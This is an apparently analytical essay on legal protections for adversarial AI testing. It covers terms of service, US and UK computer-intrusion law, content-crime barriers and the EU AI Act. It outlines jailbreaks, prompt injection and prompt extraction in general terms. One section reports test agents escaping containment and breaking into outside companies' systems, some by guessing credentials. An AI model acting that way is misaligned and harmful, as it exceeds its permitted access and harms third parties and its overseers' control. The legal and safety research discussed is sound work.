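# Regulatory Sandboxes and Legal Safe Harbors for Adversarial AI Safety Research

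## Adversarial AI testing and the forms of legal relief

Red-teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, to find its faults. AI developers took the term from computer security, where a red team attacks an organisation's defences with its permission. They now use it for attacks on AI models that look for a much wider range of faults, including dangerous instructions, leaked personal data and biased answers. Some testers are employees of the company that developed the model, some are outsiders it hires, and others have no connection with it. Testers with no connection often breach the terms that every user accepts, and they can lose their accounts, face lawsuits or, in some cases, face criminal charges.

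The debate over whether adversarial AI testers need protection took its present form in March 2024, when *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban them. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter to the same effect, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Software security researchers had gone through a similar dispute years earlier and gained some protection. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on consumer health chatbots, says AI testers are in roughly the same position as security researchers were before they gained that protection, doing useful work with no reliable way to get permission.

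### What the testing is for

A red team can adapt to the system it is testing, while a benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes this adaptability as a key advantage of red-teaming. It also cautions that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because teams with little access or few resources often miss faults. Results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the model can use. This variation is a reason to use many testers of different kinds, even when no one doubts the developer's honesty.

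*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of this testing. Testers found that GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Scientists helped assess how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, an assessment that requires specialist knowledge.

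Jailbreak research is narrower. It looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as help with building a weapon. A refusal is useful only to the extent that it withstands attempts to get around it, and jailbreak research measures how well it does. Model probing means sending a model many planned queries to learn how it works or what it contains, for instance whether it treats people of different groups differently or reproduces private details from its training data. The individual queries may not look hostile, but their volume can exceed the provider's limits on automated use.

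Much adversarial AI testing falls outside security research in the ordinary sense, since a tester can show that a model discriminates without breaking into anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists discrimination, inaccuracy and copyright infringement among the faults that testers look for, and observes that existing legal protections and company policies mostly do not cover these faults because their drafters had security holes in mind.

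### Three kinds of tester

Staff testers see a model first, sometimes before it has any safeguards. They have their employer's permission, so they face little legal risk from the company. But outsiders usually cannot check the testers' findings. Stanford HAI complained in 2025 that developers advertised their models as safe based on internal red-teaming, without releasing evaluations that others could reproduce.

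A developer that hires outside testers gains knowledge it lacks but keeps control of the work. In OpenAI's campaigns, as Ahmad and colleagues describe them, the company picks the testers, decides which version of the model they see, supplies the interface and instructions, and usually prescribes the format of their findings. OpenAI also commissions work at its own discretion from a standing network of testers, some of whom take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Ahmad and colleagues still count independent assessment among the benefits, since outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Longpre and colleagues think that a company has a conflict of interest when it chooses its own examiners. Their argument is stronger when the concern is that unwelcome findings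 will stay private. But hired testers are hard to replace for finding faults before release, because nobody else outside the company has access to the model.

Some recent arrangements fall between hired and independent testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved. Outside investigators like these are free to reach their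 own conclusions, but they need the developer's agreement to enter. The paper recommends that this agreement fix their legal protections in advance, which resolves most of the legal problems between them and the developer.

An independent tester, who is neither employed nor paid by the developer, has no such agreement. Independent testers usually start after release, using the same product as everyone else. They choose their own questions, and the developer has no control over what they publish. To the provider, however, their messages can look exactly like an attacker's. Providers wrote their prohibitions to deter attackers, and Longpre and colleagues accept that it is hard for any protection to distinguish the two groups without much cost to the company. But several of the same researchers argued in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that if bans and threats mainly discourage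 people who mean to obey the rules, malicious users will go on exploiting faults that honest testers dare not look for.

How far a provider can act on its suspicions depends on how it distributes the model. Users can reach a hosted model only through the provider's service and under its terms, so a tester needs an account, which the provider can close. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues reported that much of the research they knew of used Meta's open-weight Llama models, partly because no one could cut off a tester's account in the middle of a study. If testers favour the models that are safest for them to test, hosted models get less scrutiny than their use justifies.

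### Where the legal exposure comes from

Adversarial testing of an AI model can violate four bodies of rules. The provider's terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and the provider can close the account or sue over a breach. Computer-intrusion law, in the United States chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids access to a computer without authorisation and allows private lawsuits and prosecutions. Copyright law on access controls, in the United States section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Finally, some countries make it a crime to create or possess certain content, whatever the purpose, so a tester may commit an offence by demonstrating that a model will produce it.

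*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) identifies the differences between LLM providers' terms of service as perhaps the greatest difficulty for researchers, because a study that one provider allows may break another's rules.

### Safe harbors, sandboxes and no-action letters

A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that a tester who meets stated conditions will not face a lawsuit or punishment. Companies grant most of them. *Safe Harbor*, a guide from HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other organisations, describes a statement that good-faith researchers are authorised and "will not be subject to legal action from that organization". In the basic version, anyone who meets the conditions is protected without having to apply. The central condition is good faith, which roughly means that the tester set out to find and fix faults and took care to avoid harm, though the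 wording varies between legal texts.

Longpre and colleagues drafted a model promise for AI companies. The company would waive its terms of service for the research, treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and make no claim over access controls. In return, the tester would report faults promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and stay away from other people's data. They added a technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or restrict a tester's account for good-faith research. Without this second promise, a tester protected from being sued by the company could still lose the account needed to finish the work.

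Public bodies can grant safe harbors too. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that legal experts still advised researchers to be cautious, because defendants could not rely on the policy in court and it did not protect them from private lawsuits. A legislature can go further by writing a defence into the statute.

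A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator lets chosen firms try a product for a limited time under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. (Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment.) *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Under *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The sandboxes are for providers and prospective providers, meaning those who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service. Participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage their experiments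 do to third parties.

A no-action letter is a statement by a regulator or its staff that they do not intend to act against described conduct. *No Action Letters*, an explainer from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, outlines the procedure in securities law. A person or firm unsure whether a plan is lawful describes it to the agency's staff, who may reply that they would not recommend enforcement on those facts. The relief applies to the requester, though staff sometimes let others in substantially similar circumstances rely on it. Staff also reserve the right to change their position later. The letter covers only the agency's own enforcement, so private parties can still sue.

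### A body can waive only the claims it controls

Each of these instruments covers only the rights of the organisation that issues it. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, says in its promise to researchers, "We cannot bind any third party." If a test of GitHub's service also touches another firm's network, that firm can still sue or call the police. The safe harbor for AI research that HackerOne (2026) launched in January 2026 applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. The organisation also promises to support a researcher whom a third party pursues over authorised research. This may help, but it gives the researcher much less protection than immunity would.

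The useful thing to ask of any proposed relief is therefore who holds the claim that worries the tester.

| What the tester fears | Who holds the claim | Who can give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the account, or a suit over the terms of service | The provider | The provider |
| A private suit for computer intrusion | The owner of the computer and others whom the intrusion harms | Each of them, for its own claim |
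| A private suit over access controls | Those whom the breaking of the lock harms | Each of them, for its own claim |
| A criminal charge for intrusion, breaking access controls or unlawful content | The state | Prosecutors, by policy; the legislature, by statute |
| A fine for breach of a regulator's rules | The regulator | The regulator, through a sandbox or no-action letter |

The last row matches none of the four exposures above, which is an early reason to doubt that sandboxes and no-action letters suit testers.

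Computer intrusion complicates the scheme a little. The offence is access without authorisation, so an owner who authorises a test beforehand may remove both the offence and its own right to sue. GitHub, for example, calls research within its policy "authorized" conduct under the Act. A company's consent has no such effect on offences involving unlawful content. Longpre and colleagues therefore treat company promises as protection from civil liability only, and think that guaranteed protection from criminal liability may need a statute. Of the bodies listed, only a legislature can change everyone's claims at once, because it writes the law they rest on.

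### Protection for testers and protection for developers

"Safe harbor" can also mean nearly the opposite, a rule that shields the company behind a product from liability. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy mentions a related example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which broadly shields organisations from liability when they share information for cybersecurity purposes. In the European sandboxes, relief from fines also goes to the firms that build AI systems.

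Protection for testers and protection for developers can conflict. A tester's published finding may be the evidence an injured user needs in court, and a shield for the developer could take away that user's right to sue. A legislature could pass either protection without the other, so a bill with "safe harbor" in its title might not protect testers. Below, "safe harbor" means protection for testers.

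### Two questions and the evidence for them

Formal relief for testers would be justified if there is a chilling effect, meaning that researchers leave lawful and useful work undone for fear of legal or commercial consequences. A frightening statute that nobody enforces, and that researchers ignore, would be a weak reason for new law. Statutes and court rulings can establish which tests carry a risk on paper, and the US Copyright Office responded to AI researchers' legal arguments when it considered their request for an exemption. None of these sources shows how many people gave up a project. Audits of company policies, surveys and reported cases are better evidence of that, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their own material. They drew on informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, and so missed everyone whom the risk had already put off. That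 omission would understate deterrence, while their interest in winning protection could lead them to overstate it.

If there is a need for legal relief, the second question is which form fits it. The texts of existing promises and statutory defences show which claims they remove, but not how a company will behave when a tester embarrasses it. Sandboxes have been studied more, often in finance. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that they have reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. Those results may reflect selection effects, because a regulator that admits promising firms will later find that they did well, whether or not the programme helped them. Case histories can show how regulatory capture happens, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, but a handful of cases is weak evidence of how often it happens.

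Supporters also say that sandboxes teach regulators to write better rules. The obvious way to check is to look at the rules that followed past sandboxes, but it is hard to show that regulators would not have written the same rules without the sandboxes.

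## Which tests carry legal risk under statutes and court rulings

Lawyers disagree about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a tester who gets a chatbot to answer a question it is supposed to refuse. Congress wrote the Act in the 1980s to punish people who broke into other people's computers. This tester has not broken into a computer in the ordinary sense, and may well be a paying customer. The law is clearer, and harsher, for some other tests, such as checking whether an image model will produce sexual images of children.

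### Access "without authorization"

The main provision for testers is section 1030(a)(2)(C), which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. The first phrase describes outsiders who have no permission to use the computer, and the second describes people who have permission but use it to reach information it does not extend to. According to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), courts treat almost any computer on the internet as protected, and merely seeing data probably counts as obtaining it. A private suit usually requires losses of at least $5,000. All fifty states also have their own crimes of unauthorised access (Kerr, 2016).

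For years the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a researcher's legal exposure therefore depended on which court heard the case.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had permission to search a police database and used it to sell information. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the information was in a part of the system open to him and his improper purpose made no difference. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either may or may not enter a given area of a computer, such as a file, folder or database. In a footnote, it left open whether only a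 technical barrier such as a password can close the gate, or whether a contract or policy can too. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says the ruling brought some clarity but did not completely resolve the lower courts' disagreement.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) dealt more directly with breaches of terms. Researchers wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal district court in Washington held that breaking those terms would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An AI tester who ignores a ban on adversarial prompts is in much the same position, but a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

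In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a company had copied millions of LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's express wishes. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this probably did not violate the Act. Sacharoff explains that the court relied on the profiles having no password or other authentication to protect them. The court reached the same conclusion in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. The ruling is of limited help to AI testers because most hosted models require a login.

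A tester who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker legal position than one who merely broke the terms. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's systems after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and evading a technical block. The Daily Signal reported the view of the legal scholar Orin Kerr and others that the line between terms of use and such letters is thin or nonexistent, and raised the concern that a private company could decide what is a crime. Even so, a ban is a much more direct refusal than a clause in a long document that few people read. A tester who gives a false name to get the new account may also face risk under anti-fraud laws. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the risks these laws create for researchers who supply false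 information, including to AI models.

### Prompts that get past a model's instructions

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar analyse prompt injection, which they define as input that makes a language model act against its designer's intentions. Most jailbreaks fit this definition. The law is clearest for a person who has no permission to use the system at all, such as someone who bypasses a login. She violates section 1030(a)(2)(C) if she obtains any information. Good intentions do not help her, because courts ask only whether access was her conscious objective.

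Most testers have an account, so their liability depends on whether they exceed their authorised access. After *Van Buren*, that depends on which "areas" a language model has. A user may type into the prompt box, but it is unclear whether the developer's hidden instructions or the model itself count as a separate area. Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two answers. Some passages describe a person *entering* a part of the computer that is closed to her. On that reading, a tester who only types prompts never leaves the open part, like someone outside a locked house who tricks the occupant into shouting out a secret. Other passages describe a person *obtaining* information that is off limits, without suggesting that she must enter a closed area to get it. A content filter or hidden instruction might then be enough to put information off limits, and the jailbreak would violate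 the Act. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not certain.

The case for liability seems stronger when a tester extracts private training data or the developer's hidden instructions, which already existed and which the developer meant to withhold. When a tester gets a model to write an insulting poem or a set of dangerous instructions, the text is new, so it is difficult to identify a restricted file or folder that it came from.

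Section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the Act forbids knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer. Courts have generally held that disclosing information is not damage, so a test that only reveals information should be safe from this provision, but one that disrupts the service for other people may not be. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), an appeals court found that a labour union had plausibly caused damage by flooding a company with calls and emails that interfered with its use of its own systems. Albert and colleagues think that corrupting a model in a lasting way that affects other users could also count as damage. They see less risk where a tester plants instructions in a document that someone else's AI system later reads, because the person who then accesses the system is an unwitting third party. This gap in the law would also help malicious attackers.

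A tester facing a claim could also invoke the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech, because her "attack" consists of English sentences. The nearest precedent offers little guidance. In 2008 the Boston transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk about weaknesses in its ticket system, arguing that the talk itself would transmit harmful information under section 1030(a)(5)(A). The judge indicated at a hearing that he thought this reading too broad, but the parties settled before he wrote an opinion.

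Other scholars have reached firmer but opposing conclusions. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to describe such prompting as hacking, because the user has only asked a question and received an answer, without defeating a code restriction or faking a password. The paper makes this point more strongly about open-weight models, whose developers have already released everything there is to access.

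The narrower view fits *Van Buren* better for ordinary jailbreaks, but no court has confirmed it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, August 2026), a law firm's analysis, found no ruling on how the Act applies to frontier AI models. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms. OpenAI made this claim as a defendant, so it is evidence of how a provider may describe unwelcome prompts, not of how a judge would classify them. For a tester without a legal department, the potential cost of litigating the question is a large part of the risk.

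### The Justice Department's charging policy

Legal News reproduces the definition of good-faith security research in the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy. Under that definition, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. She must also use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if she calls herself a researcher.

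The definition fits AI research awkwardly. A tester who extracts private data from a model has a good argument that she found a security flaw, but that argument is harder to make for someone who shows that a model gives worse medical advice to women. The policy mentions "safety" in its condition on how researchers use their findings, but the purpose of the access must still be to deal with a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Justice Department confirmed the gap in protection for AI research and said it was exploring protections under the Act for people who disclose AI flaws.

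Another part of the policy may help these testers more. SC Magazine quotes the Department of Justice's commitment not to bring "exceeds authorized access" cases based on a contract or policy that limited the defendant's access, with narrow exceptions. For example, the department said that fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites do not by themselves justify federal charges. A person testing a model for bias from her own account can rely on this commitment, as far as anyone can rely on a charging policy, without showing that bias is a security flaw. The commitment is less useful after a ban, because under the department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance, prosecutors treat a person as unauthorised once the owner has clearly revoked permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that she received and understood.

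The policy has no effect on civil claims, as Mondaq points out, and it does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce state statutes and do not answer to the US Attorney General. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act requires much the same proof as the federal Act, so a test that carries legal risk under one probably carries it under the other. The department can also withdraw the policy without congressional approval, and Albert and colleagues note that it "could change tomorrow".

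### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

The British equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that kind of access and no consent from someone who does. The maximum prison sentence is two years. It is also an offence to impair a computer intentionally or recklessly through an unauthorised act.

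English courts have faced a problem similar to the one in *Van Buren*. In 1997 the High Court held that police officers who used the police computer for private purposes had not committed the basic offence. Two years later the House of Lords, then the highest court, disapproved of part of that reasoning and held that permission to see some data on a system does not extend to other data of the same sort. An English court could therefore also ask which areas of a language model a user has permission to access, with as little guidance as an American court.

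Unlike the US statute, the British Act creates only crimes, so a provider that wants to sue has to find another basis, usually contract. A tester commits the offence only if she knows the access is unauthorised, so one who honestly misread ambiguous terms has some protection. But the Act contains no defence for good-faith research, so a security researcher who enters a stranger's system to warn the owner still commits the offence. Britain has also had no equivalent of the US Justice Department's published policy for such research.

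Reform has been slow since the Home Office began reviewing the Act in 2021, while security companies campaigned for a defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. This would help people who test the software around a model. It would do little for people who test a model's outputs if Parliament defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a computer's security, although many of them commit no offence under the Act anyway.

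### Contract claims and distillation

Most adversarial testing of hosted models breaches a contract, however the hacking statutes are interpreted. A provider can close the tester's account without going to court. Suing for damages is harder because the provider would have to show a loss, and it is difficult to recover contract damages for embarrassment over a published fault.

A researcher who is safe under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can still lose on a contract claim. hiQ won its argument about the Act in the Ninth Circuit, but in 2022 a district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop copying LinkedIn's data. hiQ was a business that copied data on an enormous scale, so an academic who sends a few hundred prompts should not expect the same treatment. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms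 of Use Restrictions* argues that AI companies may have weaker contract claims, because copyright probably does not cover most model outputs or weights, which leaves developers little to license, and federal copyright law may override some of the claims that remain.

A tester who sends a model a very large number of queries has an additional difficulty, because she looks to the provider like a competitor. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Providers forbid customers to build competing models this way, and they look for it by watching for accounts that send many systematic queries. A study of whether a model treats groups of people differently also needs many systematic queries, and the provider cannot see whether the answers are later used to train a competing model.

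A US bill of October 2026 addresses distillation. How such a law affects testers depends mostly on whether it defines the forbidden conduct by its purpose. A ban on training a rival model with another company's outputs would leave safety research alone, but a ban on bulk querying against the provider's wishes would turn a breach of contract that many researchers now commit into a breach of statute. Outsiders would then find it very hard to tell who deserved an exception.

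### Images that are illegal to create

Some tests carry legal risk because of what the model produces. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess indecent images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture to check its safeguards may commit an offence if they fail, so the legal risk is greatest when the test finds a flaw.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Developers therefore cannot identify when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked. The government proposed a defence for testers it authorises by name. The memorandum is unusually good evidence of a legal barrier because it comes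 from the side that brings the prosecutions. It covers developers testing their own products as well as outsiders.

US federal law also forbids possessing computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse, and it has no general exception for research. A person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a defence, which might protect someone who came across an image by accident. A test that repeats a request many times to measure how often the safeguards fail could exceed that limit within minutes.

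A tester who generates an illegal image faces legal risk even if the developer gave permission or the model is open-weight. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the image is stored on her own disk.

### Test agents that break into other people's systems

In 2026, AI developers became potential defendants under hacking statutes because models they were testing broke into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, carrying out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some of the test environments connected. In September, Google disclosed a similar incident.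 *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

If an employee had done these things by hand, prosecutors would have a straightforward case. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, and said the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But intent would be hard to prove. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who helped write its policy on researchers, told Johnson he would not bring a case under the Act as it stands. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no person at either company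 asked the models to attack an outsider. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, replied that this excuse gets weaker with each incident. After several incidents, a company can no longer plausibly say it was surprised by what its models can do.

Cohen and colleagues instead look to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it connected to the outside world. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him.

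This argument has a weak point, because the provision they rely on applies recklessness to the damage but still requires the access itself to be intentional. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic built tests that were supposed to keep their models contained. A court could decide that a company intends whatever it sets a model to do, including attacks on the wrong target, but it would be making new law. Cohen and colleagues advise testers to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the containment they relied on and who approved it, because they can use such a record to answer an accusation of recklessness.

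The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on California's hacking statute and on a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The new law bars one defense, but the hacking statute still requires that the defendant acted knowingly. The new law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is not the plaintiff. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026,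 *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Politicians want to close the gap. An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, though it does not change what is illegal. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". Lawmakers have large developers in mind, but a university group that runs an agent to see how it misbehaves is also an operator. Third parties whose systems an agent damages have a good claim to compensation from whoever ran it. But a criminal rule that did not distinguish careless operators from careful ones who had bad luck would deter the people trying to find these failures before they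 happen in public.

### Whether the EU's research exemption covers escapes

In Europe, the same incidents have mainly raised the issue of a regulator's power to investigate and fine. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before their developer places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the work must still comply with other EU law. According to Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

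Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an anonymous Commission official who took the opposing view. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a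 laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

The exception for real-world testing does not fit well, because nobody at OpenAI intended a trial on Hugging Face. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out outside a laboratory to gather data.

The Commission has a better argument that does not depend on when the model escaped. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. On this view, the company's fault would be poor risk assessment, and the break-in would be the evidence of it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as such a failure even though the Act exempts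 research. They also said formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. The argument is plausible for a model that the company later releases, but the Commission would have to overcome the plain words of the exclusion to apply it to a model that never reaches the market.

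It is also unclear whether the duty to report incidents covers unreleased models. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty applies to providers of models already on the market, so it probably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in by an unreleased model. Yet Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend before a model is released.

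Independent testers have less at stake in this dispute than developers do. The Act puts its duties mainly on those who supply or deploy AI, and outsiders usually test a model after its release, when the exclusion for pre-market work no longer applies. The exclusion also gives no protection from national hacking laws. The AI Office's questions to providers may matter more to testers. According to Soares, the Office also asked providers in its first requests how they allow independent external testing.

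### Five tests by one researcher

The table gives the main US legal risks of five tests carried out by an American researcher with no connection to the developer. It leaves out copyright claims over access controls.

| Test | Who could act | Under what law | Whose consent would remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She sends adversarial prompts from her own account | The provider; in theory, federal or state prosecutors | Terms of service; possibly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and state hacking laws | The provider's |
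| (b) She opens a new account after a ban | The provider; prosecutors | Terms of service; the same hacking laws, with a stronger case that she had no authorisation; possibly fraud law if she gave false details | The provider's, if it knows who she is and lifts the ban |
| (c) She probes the model with a million queries | The provider; prosecutors if she deliberately disrupts the service | Terms on automated use and distillation; the damage provisions of hacking laws | The provider's |
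| (d) She checks whether an image model yields illegal images | Federal or state prosecutors | Laws against child abuse images and other forbidden content | No private party's; she needs a statutory defence or an official authorisation based on one |
| (e) She tests an agent that reaches a stranger's computer | The stranger; prosecutors | Hacking laws, if a court finds the necessary intent; negligence | The stranger's, given before the test |

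A promise from the provider would deal with most of the risk in (a), (b) and (c), which cover most chatbot testing. In (e), the provider may have approved everything the researcher did and still be unable to protect her, because she needs consent from a third party she did not expect to encounter and so could not ask in advance. She can keep the agent off the open internet, or let it reach only machines whose owners have agreed to the test.

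## What the Copyright Office found when researchers asked for an exemption

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have let AI researchers bypass access controls. It concluded that the researchers had not shown that section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers access controls, was the obstacle to their research, though it did not doubt the research's value. The recommendation is the closest thing to an official test of whether law deters AI research, but it considered only section 1201.

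### The law and the standard of proof

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to help copyright owners resist digital piracy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the decision on the exemption, gives the two most important definitions. To circumvent a technological measure means to decrypt, avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is a standard example.

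Breaking the lock can be unlawful even when the person then uses the work lawfully. A successful claimant can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss. Circumvention is also a crime if it is wilful and for profit. One of the statute's permanent exemptions covers security testing, but only with permission from the computer's owner or operator.

Congress created a procedure for exempting other lawful uses, which runs every three years. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

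Supporters of an exemption must show that at least some of the works are under copyright and that their intended use is likely to be lawful. They must also show that section 1201 itself causes the harm they complain of, and that it is more likely than not to harm users now or in the next three years. The evidence must be "real, tangible, and concrete". An exemption has limited effect because the Librarian cannot excuse anyone from a contract, another statute, or section 1201's separate ban on distributing circumvention tools.

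### The petition and its opponents

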